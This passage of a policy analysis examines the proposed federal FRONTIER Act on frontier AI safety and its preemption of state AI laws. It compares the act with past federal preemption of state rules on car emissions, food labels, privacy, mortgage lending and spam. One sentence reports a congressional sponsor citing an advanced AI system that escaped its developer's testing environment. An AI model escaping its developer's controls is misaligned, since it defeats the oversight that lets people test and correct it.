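The sponsors seem to have used "new" to mean "additional." The clause covers enforcement as well as adoption and has no cutoff date to protect older laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is "aimed at" laws like those of the three states. But the summary would not be part of the statute, and a court that presumes against preemption could reasonably choose the reading that spares existing laws. Illinois legislators passed the audit duty in 2026 but delayed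 it until 2028, so if Congress acted in 2027, a court might also have to decide whether that duty was new.

The July bill's preemption section has no end date, although some reports say it kept the draft's three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the section would restrict states permanently. The sponsors thus replaced the draft's broad but temporary preemption with a narrower version that is permanent. Compared with the draft, the July bill is better for states that want to regulate chatbots, but worse for a state that wants stricter catastrophic-risk rules in 2031, unless the Under Secretary has kept the federal rules up to date.

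The clause also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. This may matter little for transparency and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. A state could probably still require the maker of a smaller biology model to publish its safety tests on dangerous pathogens. But the section on incident reporting refers to "safety or security incidents" without consistently limiting them to catastrophic harm, so a developer might use it to challenge a state law that required reports when a medical AI repeatedly endangered patients. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that drafting problems could extend the preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers.

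State whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the clause covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees. Those protections matter because the July bill gives employees no federal channel for reporting violations.

### The gap between preemption and federal duties

Preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but many of the federal duties would start later. Suppose the president signs it on March 1, 2027, and courts read "new" as additional. The main dates would then be these:

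| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | States lose duties that go beyond the federal act; the Secretary can issue emergency orders |
| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for rules on frameworks and IVOs, and for a system to receive incident reports |
| March 1, 2028 | Deadline for federal frameworks and the first compliance audits |
| March 1, 2029 | Deadline for very large developers to hire an IVO, if the first suitable one gets its license a year earlier |
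| September 1, 2029 | Latest date for the first IVO report, if the developer hires on the last permitted day |

California's framework rules could therefore lapse up to a year before the federal ones began. Some developers would probably keep their frameworks anyway, but they could change them without breaking any law. Little would be lost on audits, since Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028 either. No state requires IVO assessments. The first report from one might not come until the second half of 2029, and the bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO.

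Congress could close most of this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect, much as the railroad safety statute does. Companies would still get a national standard and would have to obey state law for only a year or two longer.

### Five state laws under four federal proposals

The table applies each federal text to the main provisions of five state laws. The moratorium column uses the version the House passed in May 2025. Its ban also covered laws that states passed later, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) expected it to curb comprehensive frontier safety laws. The chatbot example is Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. "Uncertain" means the wording supports more than one result.

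| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | July 2026 bill | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Blocked | Mostly blocked for three years | Uncertain: depends on "new" | Stronger duties survive; its 15-day incident deadline probably gives way to 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Blocked | Mostly blocked for three years | Uncertain: depends on "new", and on the delayed start of audits | Stronger duties survive; its narrower definition of an incident probably gives way |
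| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Blocked | Developers' duties almost certainly blocked; deployers' duties uncertain | Survives | Survives |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Blocked | Bans on developing certain systems almost certainly blocked; bans on deploying them uncertain | Survives | Survives |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Blocked | Uncertain: DLA Piper and Bullock differ | Survives | Survives |

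The results for Colorado and Texas under the June draft follow Bullock's reading, though he does not separate developers' duties from deployers'. He thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced Texas's act, which bans, for example, developing AI systems with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Trahan's office acknowledged the draft would also preempt California's requirement that AI companies publish summaries of their training data.

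The results in the last column are provisional. Trahan released only a summary of her revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the text was still not public.

### Whether the trade is worth making

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because it would have blocked even light state rules on transparency. It backed the July revision after the sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The office has an obvious interest in publicizing the endorsement, but the group's change of position matches the change in the text.

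Bullock called the June draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but still thought it would do more harm than good. His main concern was that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. As models become more dangerous, states may adopt rules that were politically unrealistic in 2026. Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do, so a framework that was good in 2026 could remain in place long after it became inadequate. He also thought it made little political sense to preempt popular child safety laws with a bill that contained no child safety rules.

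He said that a true one-to-one exchange would be "a very reasonable compromise". The July bill comes close to one. It resolves his objection about child safety, but only partly resolves his objection about future laws. States could pass new rules on chatbots or hiring software, but the bill would permanently bar them from responding to a new kind of catastrophic risk with tougher audits or reporting rules.

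*Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called the June draft "disastrous" because it would leave oversight largely to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. This criticism applies less to the July bill, which contains many of those protections. But officials would still have to use their powers, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical about AI safety. Bullock thinks a statute would still be useful because a later secretary could enforce it. That is a fair reason to create federal powers early, but it does little to justify removing state duties before officials use those powers.

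The House Democrats' AI commission objected instead that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock replies that no better federal bill exists. His argument is strong if the alternative is doing nothing. It is weaker if opponents can get a better bill by waiting, and Trahan's November revision suggests that waiting got them a better offer on preemption.

Others object to displacing state laws at all. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state leaders fear losing the power to limit AI's worst effects. The privacy group EPIC still opposes federal preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter." The Center for American Progress wants federal law to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and leave states free to go further.

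Both lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act said it would protect the public from catastrophic risk and give developers clear national rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, pointed to an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents should not stay secret. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". He said the bill was "not perfect", but he wanted something that could pass and get the president's signature.

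Once fully in force, the July bill would probably do more for frontier safety than state laws alone. No state law authorizes emergency orders or requires outsiders to judge whether a developer's safety plan is good enough. The bill's preemption starts too early and has no end date. These are serious defects, but Congress could fix both and keep a national standard.

### What a federal floor would leave to trade

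If federal law set only a minimum standard, supporters of safety rules would get federal powers and keep stricter state laws. Companies would lose most of the uniformity that Obernolte's office promised in July, but they would still gain the procedural protections against emergency orders. States with weak or no frontier AI laws would have less reason to write their own.

Industry groups have shown little enthusiasm even for the July version. Broadband Breakfast notes that the CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. The CCIA's economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which assumes that companies would adopt AI faster.

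That estimate is little help in judging the FRONTIER Act. It depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws in general. A bill that displaces only catastrophic-risk rules would leave in place most of the laws that might discourage a bank or hospital from using AI, so it would produce little of the projected saving even if the estimate were right. Companies that mainly want relief from laws on hiring, lending and chatbots have little reason to accept audits and emergency orders in exchange for such narrow preemption.

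### After the midterms

Neither the safety rules nor the preemption had become law by early December 2026. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act after the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

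The election changed which party needs a deal that pairs safety rules with preemption. In 2025, Republicans controlled Congress but needed Democratic votes to pass preemption. In 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, but to pass safety rules they will need Republican senators to end a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Preemption is one of the few things they can offer Trump, who has demanded it since 2025. However, they have less reason than they did in June to accept federal rules that states cannot exceed, because they can now block any preemption bill they dislike.

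The White House has obtained some safety commitments without Congress. On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

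If the companies meet these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois first requires them, and earlier than the FRONTIER Act could require them. But the auditors may start before the standards exist. A voluntary agreement also cannot preempt state law, so it does not give companies the national standard they want. The agreement could slow legislation if members of Congress decide that the problem is under control, or speed it up if they learn from the audits what a workable law should require.

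### What has held Congress back

These bills have clearly lost support because of disagreement over preemption. Public Knowledge changed sides when the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. Bullock predicted that most of the AI safety community and some child safety advocates would support the June draft or stay neutral if its preemption were demonstrably one-to-one. These groups had no comparable objection to the federal safety rules, although many wanted them to be stronger.

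Congress has not passed serious safety rules without preemption either. Bullock considers the record of federal bills inoffensive, with two exceptions, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Neither bill is tied to preemption, yet neither has passed, which suggests that preemption is not the only obstacle.

The demand for preemption has also helped produce federal safety proposals. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost no rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked. A year later, he needed Democratic support, so he sponsored a bill with outside audits, daily fines and a federal power to suspend models. Disagreement about safety therefore seems to be a more basic obstacle to federal rules than preemption, which has led to opposition to particular bills but has also given Republicans a reason to negotiate.

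Trahan's federal floor, which would let stricter state laws survive, will test this explanation in 2027. If Republicans then abandon the audits and emergency orders, they had agreed to them in order to get preemption. If they continue to support the bill, they must want federal safety rules even without preemption, and the fight over blocking stricter state laws will have delayed rules that both parties were willing to pass.

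## Whether state laws brought federal rules sooner in earlier fields

The bargaining over the FRONTIER Act resembles earlier cases where states passed rules, companies asked Congress for a single federal rule, and Congress sometimes passed one. Several legal scholars argue that state laws can bring federal regulation sooner. If they are right, blocking state AI laws early would remove one of the main reasons for Congress to act. The history of car and food label regulation mostly supports their argument, but the history of climate and data privacy regulation does not.

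### Why an industry would ask for regulation

The legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian set out the basic idea in 1985. They argued that Congress passed its first significant air pollution laws partly because carmakers and soft coal companies wanted uniform federal standards. Both industries faced state laws that were inconsistent and increasingly strict. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, call this "defensive preemption" and add an account of what the other side wants. The combined argument has five steps:

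1. A state regulates a problem that Congress has ignored.
2. Other states pass or consider different versions, which raises costs for companies that sell nationwide.
3. Companies that opposed all regulation begin to prefer one federal rule, as long as it displaces the state rules.
4. Supporters of regulation also go to Congress, because state laws leave much of the problem unsolved.
5. Both sides now want a federal law, so Congress is more likely to pass one.

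DeShazo and Freeman call the point where both sides want federal action the "regulatory sweet spot".

Suppose each state law costs a company $4 million to follow, and a federal rule that preempts them would cost $10 million. With two state laws, the company pays $8 million and is better off opposing the federal rule. A third raises its costs to $12 million, so it is better off supporting the rule. It may switch sides earlier if it expects more states to act.

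A moratorium would cost the company nothing, so the company may hold out for one. Suppose it expects ten state laws to cost it a total of $40 million. If holding out means losing the federal deal for good, the company needs a better than 75 percent chance of getting the moratorium. If the deal will still be available after a failed attempt, the company risks only the cost of following state laws in the meantime, and even a small chance of success may be worth taking. This could explain why supporters of AI preemption tried twice in 2025 to get a ban on state laws with few or no federal rules attached before offering safety rules in 2026.

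Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, makes a more modest claim about what Congress debates rather than what it passes. Hills argues that Congress tends to avoid controversial issues and concentrate on constituent services. State laws that regulate business disrupt this habit because affected companies ask Congress for relief. Business groups also have more consistent reasons to seek preemption than their opponents have to resist it. Hills therefore wants courts to read federal statutes as leaving state law in place, so that business has to raise the issue in Congress and argue for preemption in public.

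AI fits this claim well. Congress had shown little interest in binding AI rules before states began passing them, and it has debated preemption repeatedly since May 2025, though that debate may not lead to a law.

The five-step argument can fail in several places. Companies have little reason to ask for a federal rule if they can cheaply adapt to each state or follow the strictest state everywhere, or if states copy one another closely. If companies think they can get state laws blocked without accepting federal rules, they will try that first. Supporters of regulation may also refuse to trade away state laws that they consider better than anything Congress would pass. Even if the main interest groups agree, members of Congress may vote against a bill that would hurt their own states.

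### Vehicle emissions and the California waiver

In 1954, before California regulated car exhaust, Los Angeles County's lawyer, Harold Kennedy, urged Congress to make carmakers install exhaust controls. Opponents argued, according to Kennedy and Weekes in *Control of Automobile Emissions*, that a rancher in a remote part of Wyoming had little need for an expensive device. Supporters replied that the rancher's car might later belong to a factory worker in Los Angeles. Congress did not pass a law that could require such controls until 1965.

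In the meantime, California acted alone. In 1959 its legislature told the state's director of public health to set limits on exhaust by February 1960. A state board then tested control devices against those limits, and a device became compulsory only after the board certified two that worked. Opponents compared the two-device requirement to withholding the Salk polio vaccine until somebody invented a second one. The state's attorney general thought its purpose was to encourage research.

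The California Air Resources Board (CARB) dates the first required emissions control on new cars, a system for recycling engine gases, to 1963. CARB (2026) describes the tailpipe standards California adopted in 1966 as the nation's first.

The carmakers' position changed as the theory predicts. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the industry opposed California's limits, then argued that California was a special case that neither Congress nor other states needed to follow, and asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own. According to an interview in BloombergQuint's *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (2018), "the industry panicked" once New York talked about its own standards.

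Congress acted in two stages. The first, the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act of 1965, let the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set emission limits for new vehicles. James Quigley, the department's assistant secretary, made much the same argument that AI companies make today. He told senators that if Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania each set their own standards, as a carmaker you "would go out of your mind" trying to meet them all. His example was hypothetical, since California was still the only state with final standards in March 1966, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

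The 1965 act did not mention preemption. By 1967 several other states were preparing to follow California, and the carmakers and the department asked Congress to block them. Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. But it ordered the department to waive the ban, under certain conditions, for any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had done.

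California nearly lost this exception. A House committee removed the waiver, but the full House restored it, according to Stanford University's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues 50-year struggle*. According to the BloombergQuint interview, Senator Robert Kennedy advised California's senators to present the waiver as a states' rights issue to win over Southern Democrats. Congress also had a practical reason to agree, since a carmaker that faced only one variation could still keep its costs down.

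The evidence that state laws sped up federal action is good, though stronger for the 1967 ban than for the 1965 act. Carmakers asked for the ban because other states were about to regulate. The 1965 act also had support from a federal department, and smog was spreading to other cities, so Congress might have passed something similar anyway. But Kennedy's request in 1954, when no state had exhaust limits, failed.

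Congress created the power to write federal rules two years before it displaced the states. Bullock finds that Congress followed the same order with railroads, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet, displacing state laws only after the federal government had decided how it wanted to regulate. The FRONTIER Act would partly reverse this order, since its preemption would start before many of its federal duties.

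Congress later widened the exception. In 1977 it let California's standards qualify if, taken together, they protected people at least as well as the federal ones, even if a particular standard was weaker. It also let other states adopt California's standards, but only if they copied them exactly. In 1990 it barred those states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California and federal versions, so carmakers would face at most two sets of standards.

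A similar rule for AI could let one state set a stricter frontier standard and allow others to adopt only that standard or the federal one. Developers would get most of the uniformity they want, and the country would have a way to tighten its rules when Congress is deadlocked. The rule would probably give California, where several of the largest developers are based, even more influence over national policy, which many supporters of preemption object to.

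The waiver is less secure than it once looked. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which now grants waivers, has approved more than 75 of them, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026). In February 2025 the agency reclassified three of them as "rules", which let Congress use a fast procedure to repeal them. Congress did so, and President Trump signed the repeal that June. The agency sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and reclassified another two in July, according to the court's opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*.

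On September 2, 2026, a federal judge in Washington stopped this second attempt (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The preliminary order requires the EPA to withdraw or correct its reclassifications. It does not restore the three waivers that Congress repealed in 2025. California and other states are contesting that repeal in a separate suit, and in July an appeals court partly reversed a decision that had kept trade groups out of the case (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*).

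California's exception lasted more than fifty years before Congress repealed any of these waivers. A state that accepted a similar exception in a federal AI law would run the same risk of repeal, especially if the exception needed regular approval from a federal agency.

### Food labels

The push for nutrition labels began in the late 1980s with labeling bills in many states. Food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt state rules, but President George H. W. Bush's administration doubted that preemption was necessary. State leaders feared that federal rules would be weak and that distant officials would enforce them poorly.

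In 1990, Congress answered the states' objection by writing tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change. The administration then supported preemption. This is the best example of the trade that many people want for AI, because companies got one label and consumers got a strong rule that state officials helped enforce. Fu and Phillips-Robins attribute industry's demand to bills that states were considering, which suggests that a credible threat of state laws can be enough to create such demand.

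State laws on labeling genetically modified (GM) food turned out less well for supporters of regulation. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring food producers to label GM products. Connecticut and Maine had already passed similar laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough other states did the same. About half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending.

Vermont's GM labeling law took effect in July 2016. Less than a month later, President Barack Obama signed an act that barred state labeling requirements and replaced them with what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a "far weaker" federal standard. That standard became mandatory only in January 2022. Shoppers in other states got a federal disclosure rule they might not otherwise have had, but Vermont's shoppers lost a stronger one and waited more than five years for its replacement.

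Vermont's GM labeling law clearly brought federal action sooner, but that does not show that the outcome was good policy. Experts broadly agreed that GM foods posed no additional risk, and many people thought that prominent labels would confuse shoppers. If they were right, Congress corrected a bad state law. But Congress could also replace a good state law with a weaker federal rule, because the theory explains why industry wants a federal rule but gives little basis for predicting how strong it will be.

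### Climate change and a failed prediction

DeShazo and Freeman chose climate change as their main example while climate policy was still developing. By 2007 states had set targets for renewable power, capped emissions from some power plants and begun regional trading schemes. Industry wanted a uniform federal rule that would preempt the states. Environmentalists also wanted federal action, because the state measures did not go far enough. DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to pass a climate law soon, probably with a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit.

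DeShazo and Freeman had good reasons to expect a cap-and-trade system. Greenhouse gases do little harm near their source, so environmentalists worried less about letting one factory pollute more if another polluted less. Companies liked the flexibility and the chance of receiving free permits. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

The first four steps of the theory had taken place, but the fifth did not follow. This is strong evidence that agreement between industry and its critics is not enough to get a bill through Congress.

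State pressure produced some federal climate rules without a new law from Congress. In 2009 carmakers accepted national greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, partly to avoid separate rules from California and the states that copied it. The EPA could write these standards under the Clean Air Act. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier AI models, so companies that want a binding national standard for them will probably need Congress to pass one.

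Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, explains both the early federal pollution laws and the failure to pass a climate law by which states stood to gain. By 1970, Johnston argues, the older industrial states were already regulating air pollution. They supported federal minimum standards because these also raised costs in less developed states that were competing with them for industry. A climate law, by contrast, would have helped the minority of states that relied heavily on hydroelectric and nuclear power and hurt the majority, which burned more coal and gas.

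This theory fits factories, which can move to another state, better than cars, which carmakers sell everywhere. It also offers some hope for federal AI rules, because frontier safety duties fall on a handful of companies concentrated in a few places. Most members of Congress could vote for such rules without imposing large costs on employers at home. Regional losses help explain why Congress failed on climate, but they don't explain well why it has so far failed on frontier AI.

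### Data breaches, privacy and self-driving cars

California passed the first data breach law in 2002, requiring companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal information. By 2018 all fifty states had a breach law, with different deadlines and definitions. Companies had for years asked Congress for one national rule, and President Obama proposed one in 2015. Congress required notices for breaches of health records in 2009, but it has never passed a general breach law.

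Fifty different state laws on breach notices did not produce a federal one, though the theory implies they should have. One likely reason is that companies could tolerate the differences. A company that has suffered a breach can sort its customers by state and send each group the right notice, and it can meet the shortest deadline everywhere. State officials also became used to enforcing their own laws, and in 2015 the attorneys general of 47 states and territories asked Congress not to preempt them. Demand for a federal rule never became strong enough to overcome their resistance.

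Comprehensive privacy laws, which cover personal data in most industries, spread more slowly. California passed the first in 2018, and four other states had followed by July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have displaced most state privacy laws. Both members who voted against it were from California. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, did not bring it to a floor vote, and said it did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to its enforcement provisions.

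Cantwell then helped write the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, which would also have displaced most state privacy laws. California officials opposed it for that reason, but preemption was only one of its problems. House Republican leaders disliked that it would let individuals sue companies. Civil rights groups turned against it when its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. The committee canceled its vote in June 2024, and by the end of the year 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws.

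Preemption hurt the 2022 bill more than the 2024 one. A large state with a strong law had enough influence in Congress to stop a weaker federal bill that almost everyone else on the committee supported. California could do the same to an AI bill, since it has a frontier AI law and the largest delegation in the House.

Congress came close to passing a law on self-driving cars. Nevada passed the first state law in 2011, and about 20 states had followed by 2017. That September the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, while leaving them in charge of matters like registration and insurance. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, but several Democratic senators objected that it did too little for safety and would let companies keep injured people out of court. Neither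 bill became law.

Industry had less reason to seek relief from state laws in this case, because many of them invited companies to test their vehicles and existing federal law already displaced some state rules on car design. The dispute was mainly about how strict the federal rules should be, and the same disagreement seems to be the more basic obstacle in AI.

### The cases side by side

The table shows the time from the first state law to the federal act. Where Congress passed no act, it shows the time elapsed without one.

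| Field | First state law | States with laws at the time | Years elapsed | Scope of preemption | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions, 1965 act | California, 1959 | 1 | 6 | None stated | Power to set national limits |
| Vehicle emissions, 1967 act | California, 1959 | 1, with several others preparing | 8 | All emission standards for new vehicles, with a waiver for California | Kept the power to set national limits; Congress added tough standards in 1970 |
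| Nutrition labels, 1990 | State bills in the late 1980s | No count | A few, from the first bills | States may enforce the federal rules but not change them | Tough |
| GM labels, 2016 | Vermont, 2014 | 1 in force, 2 conditional | 2 | All state GM labeling requirements | Far weaker than Vermont's |
| Climate change | Various measures before 2007 | No count | No act by 2014 | Industry wanted state rules displaced | No climate statute; some EPA rules |
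| Data breaches | California, 2002 | 50 by 2018 | No general act after 24 | Proposals would have displaced state notice laws | Health records only |
| Comprehensive privacy | California, 2018 | 5 in July 2022; 19 by the end of 2024 | No act after 8 | Bills would have displaced most state privacy laws | None |
| Self-driving cars | Nevada, 2011 | About 20 in 2017 | No act after 7, when the bills expired | Vehicle design, construction and performance | None |

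The number of state laws does not predict federal action. Congress acted when one state had emission limits and when one had a labeling law for genetically modified food in force, but not when fifty had data breach notification laws. What a law requires companies to do seems to matter more. Carmakers design engines and food companies print packages, often long before they know where the products will end up, so making separate versions for different states is expensive. A company can change a breach notice or privacy policy for each state at much lower cost because it is only a document.

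Some of the dates in the table are debatable. The table uses 1959 for California because the legislature ordered the state to set exhaust limits that year. The National Research Council says California began regulating vehicle emissions in 1957, which would make the gap before the 1967 federal act ten years. Counting from the 1966 tailpipe standards would shorten the gap to one year and put the state rules after the 1965 federal act they supposedly prompted.

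### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Fu and Phillips-Robins mostly study technologies on which Congress eventually acted. This is a sensible way to learn how Congress preempts state laws, but it can't show how often state laws lead to federal ones. Suppose states regulate a hundred subjects and Congress follows on ten. Someone who studies only those ten will see Congress follow the states every time and may conclude that state laws reliably bring federal rules, even though Congress did not follow on the other ninety.

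Leaving out the fields where Congress had not acted also makes it look faster. The average time from the first state law to the first federal act is four years for vehicle emissions and GM food labels. Adding data breaches, privacy and self-driving cars raises the average to at least 9.4 years. The true figure is higher because Congress had still not acted in those three fields when the table's counts end. Five cases are far too few to use either number as a forecast for AI.

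This selection of cases is biased toward well-known disputes in which industry asked for a federal rule. It leaves out subjects on which states legislate for decades without anyone asking Congress to step in. It also omits spam email, chemicals and mortgage lending, where federal law displaced state rules.

Congress has often acted for reasons unrelated to conflicting state laws. It created a federal aviation agency in 1958 after a series of fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft. Accidents also helped bring about federal rules on medical devices in 1976 and an independent nuclear regulator. Bullock describes how states took over most regulation of electric power from cities starting in 1907. Courts then struck down state rules on sales across state lines, which led Congress to fill the gap with the Federal Power Act in 1935.

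An AI disaster, or an alarming new model like Mythos, could therefore lead to federal rules even if states had passed none. If Congress is mostly responding to what AI systems can do, blocking state laws would delay federal rules less than the theory predicts.

### Whether AI is at the right point

Fu and Phillips-Robins also conclude from their cases that the best time for a federal law is after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before state regulation is deeply entrenched. In September 2025, they thought AI had not reached that point because the feared conflicts had not appeared.

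This idea is hard to test because whenever Congress fails to act, one can say it was too early or too late. State breach laws must have gone through a period when they were multiplying but not yet entrenched, and Congress still did not pass a general law, so the right timing does not make a federal law likely, even if it may make one possible.

AI now looks different depending on the subject:

- Frontier safety laws are not entrenched, since only California's is in force. But the three state laws are so similar that they create much less pressure for a federal rule than three conflicting laws would.
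- Chatbot laws are multiplying quickly and their details differ. They may become entrenched soon, because parents' groups and legislators in both parties support them strongly. The FRONTIER Act would leave protections for minors alone, so it offers companies little relief from these laws.
- Laws on algorithmic discrimination have moved away from the point of conflict, since Colorado replaced the strictest one before it took effect.

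Frontier safety comes closest to the conditions in which state laws bring federal rules sooner, but differing state laws put only weak pressure on developers there. As with breach notices, a developer can reuse much of the paperwork from one state in the next. That would change if states began to regulate the models themselves. Suppose New York banned models that fail one safety test, and California banned those that fail a different one. A developer that trains one model for the whole country would then be much more like a carmaker in 1967, and would have a stronger reason to accept a demanding federal rule.

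States that want federal action therefore face a tradeoff. Copying one another's laws keeps costs low and shows that states can agree without Congress, but it also makes a federal law less urgent for industry. If states pass stricter and more varied rules, a federal law might come sooner, but Congress could replace those rules with something weaker, as it did with Vermont's.

Vermont's case also weakens the argument for preempting early as a precaution. Congress overrode the state's law less than a month after it took effect. Many state AI laws give companies a long time to prepare, as Vermont's did, so Congress would probably have time to respond if a state passed a truly damaging one. But Vermont had passed its law two years before it took effect, about half the states were considering something similar, and both parties were willing to act. Congress has not shown that it can move as quickly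 on AI, though an industry with a serious complaint about one state's law would have stronger evidence to show Congress than it has now.

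## What happened after preemption in other fields

Preemption can leave people better or worse off for years, depending on what replaces state law. The strongest evidence of harm comes from mortgage lending, where national banks made riskier loans after a federal regulator exempted them from state rules. The best case for preemption is airline deregulation, which lowered fares.

### Mortgage lending after 2004

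North Carolina passed a broad law against predatory home loans in 1999, and other states followed. These laws typically restricted loans to people who could not repay them, as well as prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off an expensive loan early.

In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws against predatory lending. It replaced them with a narrower rule that barred banks from lending mainly on the value of the home they might seize, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. The OCC argued that predatory lending was mostly a problem at other lenders. Independent mortgage companies still had to follow the state laws, so economists could compare them with the exempt banks.

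Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar use this split in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019). They compare national banks with other lenders, before and after the exemption, in states with and without predatory lending laws. Suppose that in states with such laws, the share of risky loans rose by 10 percentage points at national banks and by 4 at other lenders. The difference is 6 points. If the same difference was 1 point in states that had no law to displace, the exemption explains about 5 points. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

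The study found that national banks freed from state laws made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties. Where national banks had a large share of the market, competitors still bound by state law began offering more loans with other risky features. The exemption therefore weakened lending standards even at companies it did not cover. Because those companies were the comparison group, the study may understate the exemption's total effect.

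*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) estimates that the exemption raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006, and associates this with a 3.3 percent rise in annual house price growth. Fewer borrowers fell behind on their mortgages during the boom, but more did in the bust. Someone judging the exemption in 2006 might therefore have called it a success.

*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012), by Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White, compared defaults on loans from national banks with defaults on loans from lenders that remained under state law. Default risk rose more on national banks' loans in states with strong antipredatory lending laws, as one would expect if those laws had been screening out bad loans.

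The studies support the conclusion that removing the state laws made lending riskier, but neither shows that preemption caused the financial crisis. Many of the worst loans came from lenders that the OCC's exemption did not cover, and house prices also collapsed in states that had no such laws to preempt.

Congress responded after six years with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ended the exemption for banks' subsidiaries and made it harder for the OCC to displace state consumer laws. A general federal requirement that lenders check whether mortgage borrowers could repay took effect in January 2014, ten years after the exemption.

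The comparison with AI has limits. Banks could choose between state and federal charters, and the OCC was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, so it had a reason to offer attractive terms. An AI developer could not choose its regulator. The state lending laws also banned profitable practices, whereas the state frontier laws mostly require companies to publish and report. Removing a duty to publish might change a developer's conduct less than removing a ban changed a bank's. But economists could detect the damage in lending because banks made millions of loans. Catastrophic AI incidents are rare, so a similar study would come too late to be of much use.

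### Spam and the California law that never took effect

In September 2003, California enacted a law that would have barred companies from sending commercial email to Californians without their consent. Recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004.

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, and it took effect on the day California's law would have. The act let companies send commercial email until the recipient asked them to stop. It also banned false headers and misleading subject lines, and required a postal address in each message. Internet providers and public officials could sue violators, but ordinary recipients could not. The act preempted state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, except where they banned falsehood or deception.

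In *CAN SPAM Act: An Empirical Analysis* (2009), Alex Kigerl analyzed more than two million spam emails from 1998 to 2008 and found that the act had no observable effect on the amount of spam. MX Logic, which sold email filters, reported that 97 percent of the unsolicited commercial email it sampled in 2004 violated the act.

Legitimate companies did much better. In 2005, FTC staff signed up for email from leading online retailers and then asked them to stop. *Top Etailers' Compliance with CAN-SPAM's Opt-Out Provisions* reports that 89 percent of the retailers honored every request. The act therefore worked reasonably well on companies that officials could find and sue, but badly on spammers who hid their identities.

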